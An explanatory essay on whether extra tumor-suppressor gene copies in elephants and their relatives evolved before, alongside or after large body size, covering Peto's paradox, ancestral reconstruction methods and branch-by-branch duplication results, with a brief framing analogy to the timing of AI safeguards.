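# Did tumor suppressors multiply before or after animals grew large, and what does the order imply for AI scaling and oversight?

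## Why does it matter whether tumor suppressors or large bodies came first?

Tumor-suppressor genes prevent cancer, for example by repairing DNA, halting cell division or killing damaged cells. Most mammals have one copy of the best-known tumor suppressor, *TP53*, while the African elephant has twenty, most of them shortened. Elephants also have far more cells than most mammals, and any of those cells could start a tumor, so the extra copies may reflect a very large animal's greater need for protection.

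The connection doesn't establish which came first. The ancestors of elephants might have gained extra tumor suppressor genes while they were still small, and the protection might then have allowed their descendants to grow. Growth and protection might have advanced together. Or the animals might have grown first, developed more tumors as a result, and acquired better defenses later. If defenses came first, cancer may keep a lineage from growing larger until the right mutations happen to arise. If they came last, a lineage can grow larger before it has those defenses, but it will have more tumors in the meantime.

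The order also affects where to look for defenses that could help human patients. In *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, Lynch (2025) admits that researchers, including his own group, have tended to pick their animals in advance for being large or long-lived. If the defenses evolved before the large bodies, some of them should also appear in the large animals' small relatives.

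AI developers face a similar choice. They can build safeguards before, while or after making a system more capable. Whether evolution can teach them anything depends on the order in which tumor suppressors and large bodies evolved, and on whether an animal lineage resembles a technology company in relevant ways.

### How a cell becomes cancerous

A cell copies its DNA each time it divides and sometimes makes mistakes. By adulthood, a person's cells have made about 30 trillion copies, according to *How elephants beat cancer* (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016), and the copying continues through adult life, especially in the gut, lungs, skin and bone marrow. Most of the resulting mutations are harmless, but a few help a cell escape the controls on when it divides.

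One mutation is rarely enough to cause cancer. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2022) describes cancer as a multistage process in which a line of cells has to collect a set of mutations before it turns malignant. Lynch puts the number at five or six for most cancers of adulthood. Much of the evidence for this comes from how cancer rises with age. In 1954 the epidemiologists Peter Armitage and Richard Doll found that human cancer incidence increases with roughly the sixth power of age (Balmain, 2022, *Peto's paradox revisited*). Several independent steps would produce a steep curve like this. While each mutation remains improbable, the chance that a cell has acquired one particular mutation by age t grows in proportion to t, and the chance that it has acquired six of them grows in proportion to the sixth power of t.

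Tumor-suppressor genes put obstacles along this path. One of them, *TP53*, can make a cell with badly damaged DNA kill itself, a process called apoptosis, which removes any dangerous mutations the cell carried. Gaughran and colleagues put the lifetime cancer risk for people who inherit a faulty copy of *TP53* at 73% for men and nearly 100% for women.

Genomes gain extra genes by duplication, a mutation that adds a copy of an existing gene. Sometimes a whole stretch of chromosome is duplicated, so the new gene may come with the control regions that switch it on and off. Sometimes the cell copies a gene's RNA transcript back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome. The resulting gene, called a retrogene, usually lacks the original's control regions. Both kinds of duplication contributed to the elephant's *TP53* copies. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016) concluded in *TP53 copy number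 expansion* that one retrogene formed, and that repeated duplication of the stretch of chromosome around it then produced the 19 retrogenes elephants have today, in addition to the one original gene.

Extra copies of a tumor suppressor gene can help protect against cancer. Vazquez and Lynch (2021), in *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians*, point to mice engineered to carry an additional *TP53* gene with its native control regions, which get less cancer and age normally. Mice in which *TP53* is simply overactive also resist cancer, but they age prematurely and die early. How the gene is regulated therefore matters as much as the number of copies, which complicates any attempt to date a defense. A retrogene may stay inactive for a long time before it acquires the regulatory sequences needed to turn it on. The date of a duplication is thus the earliest that the copy could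 have protected an animal, and the protection may have begun much later.

### Peto's paradox

Simple probability suggests that large animals should get more cancer. Suppose that every cell has the same small chance p of turning malignant over some period, and that one malignant cell is enough to cause a tumor. An animal with C cells then gets cancer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^C. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, illustrates the formula with a p of one in a million. The risk is about 1% at 10,000 cells, 63% at a million, and 95% at three million. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, so the true p must be far smaller, but risk still rises with cell number in the same way. A longer life raises p because each cell has more time to collect mutations. Within a species, the expectation holds reasonably well. Taller people get more cancer than shorter people,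 and large dogs get more than small ones.

The expectation that more cells and longer lives bring more cancer seems to fail between species. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer (Tollis, Boddy and Maley 2017, *Peto's Paradox*). *Resolving Peto's paradox* (Nunney 2020) calculates that if only size and lifespan changed, a 1% lifetime risk in a mouse would become a 100% risk in an animal with the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale. Peto's paradox is the claim that cancer is nevertheless not more common in large, long-lived species. This claim is now disputed. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues 2025) reports more cancer in larger species, while Simons and others reply that the paradox remains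 because the increase is modest and cell numbers predict an enormous one. Both sides accept that large species get less cancer than their size alone would predict, so something must protect these animals, and we can ask whether it arose before or after they grew large.

### How much protection does an elephant need?

A simplified version of the multistage model puts a rough figure on it. The formula, which Lynch takes from Peto, is

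K ≈ D × t^6

where K is intrinsic cancer risk, D is the species' maximum body mass and t is its maximum lifespan. Mass stands in for the number of cells, since large and small animals have cells of similar size. Doubling the mass doubles the risk. Doubling the lifespan multiplies it by 2^6, or 64.

An African elephant weighs 4,800 kg. The rock hyrax, one of its closest living relatives, weighs 3.6 kg and looks like a large guinea pig.

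- The mass factor is 4,800 / 3.6, or about 1,333.
- The elephant's maximum lifespan is about 3.16 times the hyrax's, and 3.16^6 is about 1,000.
- The product is about 1.3 million.

Lynch's commentary gives a total of about 13.37 million for the same pair. It lists the factors as 13,333 for lifespan and 1,024 for mass, but its own workings (ten doublings for lifespan, 4,800 kg over 3.6 kg for mass) give 1,024 for lifespan and 1,333 for mass. The two factors appear to be swapped, and one seems to have an extra digit, so the printed total is about ten times too high.

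Lynch puts cancer prevalence at about 4.5% in both the elephant and the hyrax. On this model, even by the smaller figure, the elephant would need defenses more than a million times as effective as the hyrax's to achieve that. Modest improvements at several steps could be enough, because their effects multiply. If a cancer needs six mutations, a tenfold cut in the rate of each one lowers the overall risk by a factor of 10^6, or one million.

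For the same reason, a 20% error in the ratio of lifespans changes the figure threefold. Living about three times as long raises the elephant's risk nearly as much as weighing 1,333 times as much, so a lineage could need better defenses without growing at all. K is calculated from size and lifespan, not from tumor data, so a change in K is not evidence that a defense exists.

### Giants in a family of small animals

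To find out which change came first, biologists need large species with small close relatives, so that they can see which genes the two share. Afrotheria, the mammal group that contains the elephants, suits the purpose unusually well. Vazquez and Lynch give these approximate maximum weights for its members:

| Group | Living species | Extinct giants |
|---|---|---|
| Golden moles | 70 g | – |
| Tenrecs | 120 g | – |
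| Elephant shrews | 170 g | – |
| Aardvarks | 60 kg | – |
| Hyraxes | 3 kg | *Titanohyrax*, 1,300 kg |
| Sea cows | Manatees, 322–480 kg | Steller's sea cow, 8,000–10,000 kg |
| Elephants and their extinct kin | African savanna elephant, 4,800 kg | *Mammut borsoni*, a mastodon relative, 16,000 kg |

The last four rows form a branch called Pseudoungulata, or Paenungulata if the aardvarks are left out. Within it, elephants and sea cows make up Tethytheria, and elephants and their extinct relatives make up Proboscidea. Each of these nested groups has a stem lineage, the stretch of the tree that leads to the group's last common ancestor. Much of the argument over order is about which stem lineage a given duplication belongs to.

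Vazquez and Lynch estimate that the ancestor of all Afrotherians weighed about a quarter of a kilogram. Giants evolved from it at least three times, among the hyraxes, the sea cows and the elephants. A single increase in size accompanied by new genes could be a coincidence, but three separate increases within one group come closer to a repeated experiment. The three lineages do, however, share part of their ancestry and therefore some of their genes.

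### What each order predicts

Most early work on elephants assumed that cancer defenses and body size increased together. On this view, which we call *alongside*, copy number and body mass should increase on the same branches of the evolutionary tree, and relatives that stayed small should have few extra copies. Sulak and colleagues reported a pattern like this for *TP53*. They found 19 retrogenes in the African elephant but only one each in the rock hyrax and the manatee, and they described the increase as coinciding with the evolution of large bodies. Vazquez and Lynch started from the same idea when they extended the search to about 18,000 genes. They expected duplicated tumor suppressors to be especially common on the branches where animals grew larger.

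If defenses came *before* size, the extra copies should instead appear on early branches, and small living relatives should have them too. When an elephant and a hyrax share a duplication, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor already had it. Vazquez and Lynch were surprised to find duplicated tumor suppressors in small Afrotherians as well as large ones. They conclude cautiously that the duplications may have lowered cancer risk "either prior to or coincident with" the evolution of larger bodies, which covers two of the three possible orders.

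Lineages shrink as well as grow, so extra tumor suppressor copies in a small animal are weaker evidence that the copies came before large bodies than they first appear. Birds, the extreme case, descend from dinosaurs that weighed well over 100 kg. In *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025) used a simulation to test whether birds might still carry defenses that suited those larger ancestors. In their model, birds could keep the defenses if mutations that change them were rare enough, but the surplus protection decayed if such mutations were common and the defenses had drawbacks. The hyrax is a milder case. Vazquez and Lynch estimate that its common ancestor with elephants and sea cows weighed about 25 kg, several times as much as a living rock hyrax. A duplication that all three inherited from that ancestor would still predate elephant-sized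 bodies, but it need not have arisen in an animal as small as a hyrax.

The remaining possibility is that defenses came *after* size. The tree should then contain large ancestors with few extra copies, and the copies should appear only on later branches. This could happen if a lineage grew somewhat faster than its defenses improved and tolerated the extra deaths in the meantime. In *Paradoxical indeed* (2025), Compton, Vincze and colleagues suggest that rapid changes in body size could produce such a lag. One objection is that large, long-lived animals can exist only if they are already robust against cancer, as *Size, longevity and cancer* (2016) puts it. Gaughran and colleagues also cite models in which elephants with a human risk per cell division would all die young. This objection works against a full-sized elephant with no added protection, but it has much less force against a lag.

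Some dog breeds may have grown large faster than their cancer defenses could evolve. Breeders created most modern European breeds within the last 200 years and made some of them very large. In *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, da Silva (2026) compared these breeds with "ancient" ones more than 500 years old, reasoning that older breeds have had longer to evolve defenses that match their size. In modern breeds, the share of deaths due to cancer rises from 17% at a body weight of 10 kg to 29% at 50 kg. Ancient breeds live about 1.3 years longer than modern breeds of the same weight and have smaller litters, which would make sense if cancer defenses reduce reproduction. The direct evidence on cancer is thin, since da Silva had cancer mortality figures for only three ancient breeds, and he calls the support tentative. Dogs make it plausible that size can outpace defenses for a few centuries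 when owners feed and protect the animals, but they don't show that the gap could persist for millions of years in a wild lineage.

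## How can genomes and fossils show which change came first?

People know roughly when large dogs appeared, but for elephants, biologists have to reconstruct the histories of both body size and gene copies and place them on the same evolutionary tree. They use ancestral reconstruction, which statistically estimates the traits of ancestors that nobody can measure. Several of the errors in this procedure make one order look more likely than another.

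### Estimating what an ancestor weighed

Biologists usually start with Brownian motion, a model in which a trait drifts up and down at random. They apply it to the logarithm of body mass, so that a doubling counts the same in a shrew as in an elephant. Along a branch of duration t, the change in log mass is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ²t, where σ² is the rate of evolution. Large changes are therefore more likely on longer branches, and growth is as likely as shrinkage. The best reconstruction is the set of ancestral masses that makes the full set of changes on the tree most probable.

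With only two living species, equally distant from their common ancestor, the ancestor's estimated body mass is halfway between theirs on the log scale. A 3 kg hyrax and a 4,800 kg elephant would give √(3 × 4,800), or 120 kg. Adding smaller relatives to the tree lowers the estimate.

Brownian motion models reconstruct sudden growth poorly. In *Inferring ancestral states without assuming neutrality or gradualism*, Elliot and Mooers (2014) simulated a trait on a tree of six species, then multiplied one species' value by ten to mimic a burst of evolution. The Brownian motion estimates for several ancestors rose sharply. The model assumes that changes follow a normal distribution, which makes one huge change so improbable that many moderate changes fit better, so it spreads the burst over neighboring branches. Sudden growth in a lineage will therefore seem to start too early and finish too late,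 which is a serious fault when trying to establish the order of events.

Elliot and Mooers proposed a "stable" model instead. It draws changes from a distribution with heavier tails, so most changes are small but an occasional large jump is plausible. At α = 2 the model is identical to Brownian motion, and lower values of α make large jumps more common. Body masses from 1,679 mammal species gave an α of about 1.55. The two models did about equally well on traits simulated with Brownian motion. On traits simulated with α = 1, the squared errors under Brownian motion were roughly 5 to 100 times larger than under the stable model.

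Their reconstructions for real mammals can also be set beside early fossils:

| Common ancestor of living | Brownian motion | Stable model | Early fossils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placental mammals | 1.24 kg | 0.33 kg | 0.015–0.025 kg |
| Afrotheria | 1.73 kg | 0.36 kg | – |
| Sea cows | 90 kg | 341 kg | 488 kg |
| Elephants | 1,478 kg | 2,929 kg | over 2,000 kg |

The stable model is more accurate for sea cows and placental mammals, although its estimate of the placental ancestor's weight is still more than ten times too high. The fossils are early members or relatives of each group and probably not the ancestors themselves, so this is only a rough check.

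Researchers can also include fossils in the reconstruction itself. Vazquez and Lynch call them essential because several lineages may have grown large independently from a small ancestor, and this is not always visible from living species alone. For example, every living hyrax is small, so a tree without fossils contains no sign that giant hyraxes ever existed.

For the Afrotherian ancestor, however, including fossils changed the estimated body mass only slightly. In *Fossils and living taxa agree on patterns of body mass evolution*, Puttick and Thomas (2015) used the stable model and got 0.10 kg with extinct species and 0.13 kg without them. Switching to Brownian motion moved the estimate far more, to 1.45 kg. Fossils did narrow the uncertainty, lowering the upper end of the 95% interval from about 12 kg to just under 1 kg. On a tree built from molecular data alone, the upper end reached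 761 kg. Puttick and Thomas warn that other groups may behave differently. Some of the fossil weights are also estimates, mostly based on molar size, which they used where they found no published figure.

Vazquez and Lynch inserted the Puttick and Thomas tree into a larger mammal tree and applied the stable model. Their best estimate for the Afrotherian ancestor is 0.26 kg, but the interval printed beside it, 0.31 to 3.01 kg, doesn't contain that value, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. Their interval for the ancestor of the hyraxes is also wide, from 2.9 to 118 kg. An ancestor at the top of that range would have been a fairly big mammal that lived before any of the known giant hyraxes.

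### Counting the copies of a gene

Vazquez and Lynch counted copies with a reciprocal best-hit search. They took the sequence of a human gene and looked for every match in another genome, such as the manatee's. They then searched the human genome with each match and counted it as a copy if the best result was the original gene. Genes in the same family have similar sequences, and this second search removes matches that belong to a different gene in the family. Vazquez and Lynch left out some groups of genes for which the method was unreliable, such as the 499 odorant receptors, and found matches for 13,880 of the remaining 18,011 genes.

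A raw count of hits can be badly wrong. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, and in a poor assembly one gene may lie scattered over several unconnected fragments. The search then reports several hits where the animal has a single gene. Vazquez and Lynch correct for this with a statistic they call estimated copy number by coverage, or ECNC:

ECNC = total hits, summed over all nucleotides ÷ number of nucleotides hit at least once

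Take a human gene of 1,000 nucleotides. Suppose that 600 of them are hit twice in the other genome, 300 once and 100 never.

- The total number of hits is (600 × 2) + (300 × 1) = 1,500.
- The number of nucleotides hit at least once is 600 + 300 = 900.
- ECNC is 1,500 / 900, or about 1.67.

Suppose instead that the genome has only one copy, broken into three fragments that don't overlap. The search reports three hits, but each nucleotide is hit only once, so ECNC is 1.0. Vazquez and Lynch counted a gene as duplicated only if it had at least two hits and an ECNC of at least 1.5, so the first gene counts but the broken one doesn't. They chose 1.5 because it gave the fewest false positives in a test set. This cut-off excludes some partial duplicates. For example, if a genome has one complete copy of a gene and a second copy that covers only 40% of it, ECNC is 1.4 and the gene isn't counted as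 duplicated.

Ancient DNA often requires a different method. For mammoths, Sulak and colleagues matched short stretches of DNA directly to the elephant's *TP53* copies and compared the number of matches with the number at regions known to occur only once in the genome. If the retrogenes together have 14 times as many matches as a single-copy region of the same length, the animal had about 14 retrogenes. This works only with enough DNA. They had 518,925 stretches of sequence from an American mastodon between 50,000 and 130,000 years old, but only three matched any *TP53* gene or retrogene, so their estimate of three to eight retrogenes in the mastodon is weakly supported.

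### Finding the branch

After counting the copies of a gene in each species, researchers work out where on the evolutionary tree the number changed. Suppose elephants and manatees have two copies, while hyraxes and aardvarks have one. A single duplication on the Tethytherian stem lineage, which led to elephants and manatees after hyraxes had split off, explains the pattern. An older duplication could also explain it, but only if hyraxes later lost the extra copy, which requires a second event.

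Vazquez and Lynch weighed such alternatives with a statistical model that assigns a probability to each possible copy number in each ancestor. They accepted a reconstruction if its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data and the model, was at least 0.80. A reconstruction that barely passes still has a one in five chance of being wrong, even if the model is right. The model is also crude, because it treats all changes in copy number as equally likely, whether a gene loses one copy, gains one, or jumps from one copy to ten.

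The tree may also be wrong. Seiffert (2007), in *A new estimate of afrotherian phylogeny*, combined DNA with anatomy and found that an analysis of living species alone grouped aardvarks with elephant shrews. When he added extinct species, aardvarks moved next to the group of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes, but that result changed again when he removed some species. The placement of aardvarks affects how we interpret a duplication found in aardvarks, hyraxes, manatees and elephants but missing from elephant shrews. If aardvarks belong with the elephants, the duplication happened once, on the Pseudoungulate stem. If they belong with the elephant shrews, that stem doesn't exist, and the gene must have either duplicated earlier and then lost the extra copy in elephant shrews, or duplicated twice. Elephants and sea cows stayed together in both of Seiffert's trees, so duplications on the Tethytherian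 stem are better supported.

### Dating copies from their differences

The branch on which a gene duplicated gives only a range of possible dates. To narrow that range, biologists can compare the two copies, which mutate independently after the duplication and so build up differences. Suppose the copies differ at 10% of their sites, and each changes at 0.1% of its sites per million years. The difference between them then grows by about 0.2% per million years, which puts the duplication about 50 million years ago.

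Because genes don't change at a constant rate, Sulak and colleagues built a family tree of *TP53* genes and retrogenes that let the rate vary between branches, and dated it by fixing the approximate ages of five splits between mammal groups. A gene tree can also distinguish one shared duplication from several separate ones, which copy counts alone cannot do. The rock hyrax, the manatee and the small hedgehog-like tenrec each have one *TP53* retrogene. The hyrax and manatee retrogenes group with the elephant's, as expected if all three descend from one duplication, but the tenrec's groups with the tenrec's own *TP53* and must have arisen separately. The choice of method can affect the answer, since Sulak and colleagues put the first elephant retrogene on the Paenungulate stem, while Vazquez and Lynch, working from counts, put it one branch later.

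A date can depend more on the calibration than on the sequences. Sulak and colleagues used five calibration ages, including one of 64.2 million years for the Paenungulate ancestor, with a standard deviation of one million. That assumption alone gives a 95% range of 62.2 to 66.2 million years. They dated the first retrogene to about 64 million years, with a range of 62.3 to 66.2, so the date may come almost entirely from the calibration. The standard deviation was also too small, since Puttick and Thomas dated the same ancestor to 61.5 million years by one method and 99.3 million by another. An error in this calibration would change the retrogene's date but not its branch, because the retrogene would still have arisen before hyraxes split off. The dates of later duplications depend more on the clock, since none of the five calibrations is younger than 64 million years.

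Sulak and colleagues wanted to date the copies to test whether they could have helped elephants evolve large bodies. They reasoned that the copies had to appear before or during the growth to have helped. If the copies began multiplying rapidly only once the animals were already large, they could not have made the growth possible, but they might still have lowered the large animals' cancer rate, as the *after* order proposes.

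### Errors that make duplications look earlier or later

Comparing an ancestor with its descendant can't show which of two changes on the branch between them came first. If the ancestor weighed 25 kg and had one copy of a gene, and the descendant weighed 300 kg and had two, the second copy could have appeared at any point during the growth. The elephant lineage has few splits that would divide its history into shorter branches. On the dates that Sulak and colleagues use, the Paenungulate ancestor lived about 64 million years ago and mastodons separated from elephants about 25 million years ago. Among the species in these genome comparisons, only the sea cows branch off between those dates. Fossils can show in finer detail when body mass changed during those 39 million years, but they contain no DNA that could show when genes were copied. A dated gene tree helps only a little, because the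 95% interval for the main burst of *TP53* copying is nearly 18 million years wide.

Poor genome assemblies inflate the number of duplications. Vazquez and Lynch counted 3 to 8% of genes as duplicated in elephants, sea cows, hyraxes and aardvarks, but 13 to 24% in the other species they examined. Counts rose as assembly quality fell, most strongly in the golden mole and the elephant shrew. ECNC corrects for a gene in pieces, but not for an assembly that mistakenly contains the same stretch twice. Since the worst assemblies are those of small animals, false duplicates make the small relatives look better defended than they are, which favors the view that defenses came first. Duplications shared by several species are more reliable evidence, because the same false copy would have to appear in each one.

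Missing data have the opposite effect. Vazquez and Lynch describe "ghost" duplications. Suppose a gene duplicated on the Tethytherian stem, survived in elephants and in Steller's sea cow, and disappeared from the manatee. Their analysis had no genome for Steller's sea cow, so with one copy in the manatee and two in the elephant, the method places the duplication on the elephants' own branch, after the split from sea cows. Gaps in ancient genomes cause a similar error. If a gene is missing from the mammoth and mastodon data, a duplication that all elephants inherited can look like two or three recent ones in the living species. A cancer defense that evolved well before the giant species may then appear to have evolved with them or after them.

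The missing genomes of extinct giants are a larger gap. The only ancient genomes in the analysis come from two mammoths, a mastodon and the straight-tusked elephant, all in the elephant order. There are none from *Titanohyrax* or from *Deinotherium*, an extinct elephant relative that weighed about 12,000 kg. Three lineages produced giants, but only one has genetic data from its giants. If *Titanohyrax* had its own extra tumor suppressors, they were lost when it went extinct, and researchers can use the rock hyrax to infer only what the two had in common.

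Finally, a copy may do nothing. The usual sign of a dead gene is a premature stop signal, which cuts the protein short. This sign is unreliable for *TP53*, because every *TP53* retrogene in the elephant has such a signal and yet some of them help make elephant cells more sensitive to DNA damage. Activity is a better guide, but Sulak and colleagues found signs of it in only about five of the 19 retrogenes. They suggest that evolution may have preserved a few working copies while the total rose by chance. If so, a graph of copy number against body size doesn't show how the strength of the defense changed with size. Vazquez and Lynch had data on gene activity for the African elephant, the manatee and an armadillo, but none for hyraxes, aardvarks, tenrecs, golden moles or elephant shrews. The argument that defenses came first relies on extra copies in these small animals, and nobody in these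 studies checked whether the copies were switched on.

### Why calculated cancer risk cannot settle the order

Vazquez and Lynch also report how much cancer risk decreased along each branch. These figures match growth very well because of how they are calculated, so they don't provide a third history alongside body size and gene copies.

It starts from the earlier formula for intrinsic cancer risk, K ≈ D × t^6. Nobody knows how long an extinct ancestor lived, so Vazquez and Lynch predicted its lifespan from its estimated mass, using the relationship between the two across species. If lifespan rises with some power b of mass, then t^6 rises with mass to the power 6b, and

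K ∝ D^(1 + 6b)

An ancestor's K therefore depends only on its body mass. The last step is to assume that actual cancer rates have stayed about the same. Defenses must then have improved by as much as K rose, and that improvement is the reported "reduction" in risk.

The published figures confirm this. Counting growth in doublings of mass and the reduction in risk in halvings gives the same ratio on each of three successive stem lineages:

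| Stem lineage | Growth in mass | Doublings of mass | Halvings of risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoungulata | 67.36-fold | 6.07 | 13.37 | 2.20 |
| Paenungulata | 1.45-fold | 0.54 | 1.17 | 2.18 |
| Tethytheria | 11.82-fold | 3.56 | 7.84 | 2.20 |

A ratio of 2.2 means that b is about 0.2. The calculation therefore gives a roughly 160-fold reduction in risk for every tenfold increase in mass, on any branch, whatever happened to the animals' genes. For living species, it uses recorded lifespans, which add some real information about longevity.

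The reductions therefore can't distinguish the three orders. If the defenses had evolved ten million years before the growth, the calculation would still put the reduction on the branch where the animals grew. It would also put the reduction there if the animals had grown first and suffered more cancer until their defenses caught up, because it assumes that no ancestor ever had a raised cancer rate. Similar cancer rates in living elephants and hyraxes don't justify that assumption, since a lag that ended millions of years ago would not affect their rates today.

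The gene data don't have this problem because Vazquez and Lynch found duplications by comparing DNA sequences, without using body mass or lifespan. They could therefore find a duplicated tumor suppressor even on a branch where the animals stayed small.

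## Did tumor-suppressor duplications come before large bodies in the elephants' family?

Vazquez and Lynch unexpectedly found duplicated tumor suppressors on branches where the animals stayed small. Earlier studies had looked only at genes, such as *TP53*, that biologists already suspected of protecting elephants. Such studies can't show whether elephants have unusually many extra tumor suppressors or have just been studied more. Vazquez and Lynch therefore searched for copies of 18,011 genes, whatever their function, and tested on which branches the duplicated genes were especially likely to be cancer-related. They predicted that this would be true only of branches with large increases in size.

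The branches leading to elephants and sea cows stood out for their tumor-suppressor duplications, but so did the branch leading to tenrecs and golden moles, which weigh around 100 g. Growth therefore can't be the only reason that tumor suppressors multiply. The duplications in elephants' own ancestors are more informative than those in the small animals about whether elephants had their defenses before they grew.

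### How the search detected defenses

The genomes came from 13 Afrotherians. Nine are living species: three elephants (African savanna, African forest and Asian), the manatee, the rock hyrax, the aardvark, a tenrec, a golden mole and an elephant shrew. The four extinct species are the woolly and Columbian mammoths, the American mastodon and the straight-tusked elephant. A sloth and an armadillo, from outside Afrotheria, served for comparison. In an earlier version of the work, *The Role of Gene Duplication in Mediating Peto’s Paradox*, Vázquez Díaz (2020) reported a median of 940 duplicated genes per genome.

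Most of these genes have no known connection to cancer. To find out whether cancer genes were overrepresented, Vazquez and Lynch tested for pathway enrichment using Reactome, a database that groups genes by biological process. Suppose 180 of the 18,011 genes, or 1%, belong to a DNA repair pathway. If 83 genes duplicated on a branch, we would expect about one of them to belong to that pathway. Chance alone would produce five or more less than once in 500 tries, so a pathway with five would count as enriched. Vazquez and Lynch then calculated what share of the enriched pathways on each branch involved cancer.

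Some pathways will look enriched by chance, and Reactome contains many cancer pathways. To estimate what share of enriched pathways would be cancer pathways by chance, the researchers ran the same analysis on 5,000 random sets of genes. The share was 12 to 18% in the smaller sets. For larger sets, they used a flat figure of about 15%.

The resulting percentages describe which kinds of genes duplicated, not how many tumor suppressors an animal gained or how well it resisted cancer. The pathways also overlap, so one duplicated gene can make several of them look enriched. On the branch leading to the two mammoths, for example, 62 pathways came out as enriched even though only five genes duplicated.

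### The results, branch by branch

The table lists the main branches, with estimated body masses at the start and end of each. It includes only duplications that arose on the branch itself, so the hyrax's count, for example, excludes copies inherited from its ancestors.

| Branch | Change in body mass | Genes duplicated | Cancer pathways among enriched pathways | Share in random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
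| Pseudoungulate stem | 0.26 to 17 kg (67-fold) | 9 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 15% |
| Paenungulate stem | 17 to 25 kg (1.45-fold) | 28 | 4 of 22 (18%) | 13% |
| Tethytherian stem | 25 to 297 kg (11.8-fold) | 83 | 29 of 46 (63%) | 19% |
| Proboscidean stem | 297 to 4,114 kg (14-fold) | 157 | 26 of 67 (39%) | 10% |
| Aardvark | 17 to 60 kg (3.5-fold) | 504 | 38 of 100 (38%) | 15% |
| Manatee | 297 to about 330 kg (1.1-fold) | 484 | 10 of 47 (21%) | 15% |
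| Rock hyrax | 25 to 3 kg (shrank) | 383 | 1 of 35 (3%) | 15% |
| Afrosoricida stem (tenrecs and golden moles) | No major growth | 79 | 10 of 27 (37%) | 15% |
| Tenrec | No major growth | 587 | 22 of 100 (22%) | 15% |

Several of Vazquez and Lynch's growth figures can't be right, so the table uses their estimated masses where the two conflict. They give the aardvark the same 67.36-fold growth as the Pseudoungulate stem, which would make an aardvark weigh more than a ton. They also report 1.6-fold growth on the hyrax branch, although it runs from a 25 kg ancestor to a 3 kg animal.

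The Proboscidean stem matters more. Vazquez and Lynch give its increase in body size as 1.39-fold in one place and 1.06-fold in another, but neither figure fits the branch on which they count the 157 duplications. Their body-size tree includes early fossil members of the elephants' order and starts the order at 412.5 kg. Their gene tree has no DNA from those early members, so its "Proboscidea" is the common ancestor of mastodons and elephants, which they put at 4,114 kg. The 157 genes therefore duplicated somewhere between the 297 kg Tethytherian ancestor and the 4,114 kg ancestor of mastodons and elephants.

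The 4,114 kg figure is uncertain. Vazquez and Lynch describe the last step up to it as a 2.69-fold increase, but 412.5 kg multiplied by 2.69 is only about 1,110 kg. The 2.69 is consistent with the fall in calculated cancer risk that they report for the same step. The increase was probably from an intermediate ancestor of about 1,530 kg that they don't list. If 4,114 kg is the mistake instead, growth along the whole Proboscidean stem was closer to fourfold than 14-fold, still far more than 1.06-fold.

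The first row depends on the 0.26 kg estimate for the Afrotherian ancestor, which falls outside the interval printed with it. The estimate agrees with the 67-fold growth, so the interval is more likely to be the misprint. If the interval is correct, the growth was between 6-fold and 56-fold.

### The line of descent to elephants

Elephants could inherit duplications only from their own ancestors, so only the first four rows of the table bear directly on whether the duplications or large bodies came first.

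The Pseudoungulate stem, the earliest of these branches, had the largest proportional growth, but its duplicated genes showed no detectable enrichment for cancer pathways. Body mass increased 67-fold on this branch, accounting for six of the roughly 14 doublings between the first Afrotherians and the ancestor of mastodons and elephants. This fits tumor suppressors multiplying after the animals grew, but it is weak evidence. Vazquez and Lynch found only nine duplicated genes on the branch, and they warn that so few genes give the test little power. In random gene sets of this size, only one or two of every ten enriched pathways are cancer pathways, so finding none is unsurprising. If the ten pathways were independent, it would happen about one time in five.

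The animals on this branch may also have had defenses that the search could not detect. By Vazquez and Lynch's formula, 67-fold growth and the longer life that goes with it would raise intrinsic cancer risk about 10,000-fold. Either the formula greatly overestimates the risk at these sizes, or something other than extra gene copies protected the animals. Vazquez and Lynch mention several possible defenses, including changes to the DNA that regulates genes, changes within the genes themselves, and immune cells that recognize cancer.

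If tumor-suppressor duplications came before large bodies, the evidence should be clearest on the Paenungulate stem. The animals on this branch hardly grew, every hyrax, sea cow and elephant descends from them, and all the giants in those groups came later. But the evidence is slight. Four of the 22 enriched pathways (18%) were cancer pathways, and chance would give about three (13%). Vazquez and Lynch count the branch as enriched because its percentage is higher, but they don't test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Many random sets of pathways would also be above the random average.

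The result for this branch also changed between versions of the paper. In the text of a September 2020 preprint, Vazquez and Lynch reported no enriched cancer pathways on the Paenungulate stem. A reviewer noticed that percentages in the text disagreed with those in the table, and Vazquez and Lynch replied that the table was correct. The individual genes may be better evidence here than the percentage, because the 28 genes include *STK11*, a tumor suppressor that also helps regulate *TP53*.

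The Tethytherian stem has by far the strongest result. Vazquez and Lynch found 29 cancer pathways there, compared with the eight or nine expected by chance. The preprint also had 29, although its total number of enriched pathways was different. Body mass rose almost 12-fold on the same branch, so the result fits *alongside*. It also fits *before* if "large" means elephant-sized. The ancestor at the end of the branch weighed about 300 kg, less than a tenth as much as the ancestor of mastodons and elephants, and its descendants already had these copies when they grew further.

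On the Proboscidean stem, the number of duplicated genes nearly doubled again, to 157, and 26 of the 67 enriched pathways were cancer pathways, compared with an expected six or seven. The share of cancer pathways fell from 63% to 39% because more pathways of other kinds were enriched. The number of cancer pathways barely changed, so the drop doesn't mean that evolution was adding fewer defenses. This branch again fits *alongside*, but it is so long that the table would look the same if all the duplications had come before the growth, or after most of it.

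### What the smaller relatives add

Vazquez and Lynch gave up their original hypothesis mainly because of the results in the Afrosoricida and tenrec rows. Tenrecs and golden moles never became large, yet cancer pathways made up 37% of the enriched pathways on their shared stem and 22% on the tenrec's own branch. If tumor suppressors multiplied only when lineages evolved larger bodies and needed them, neither result should have occurred.

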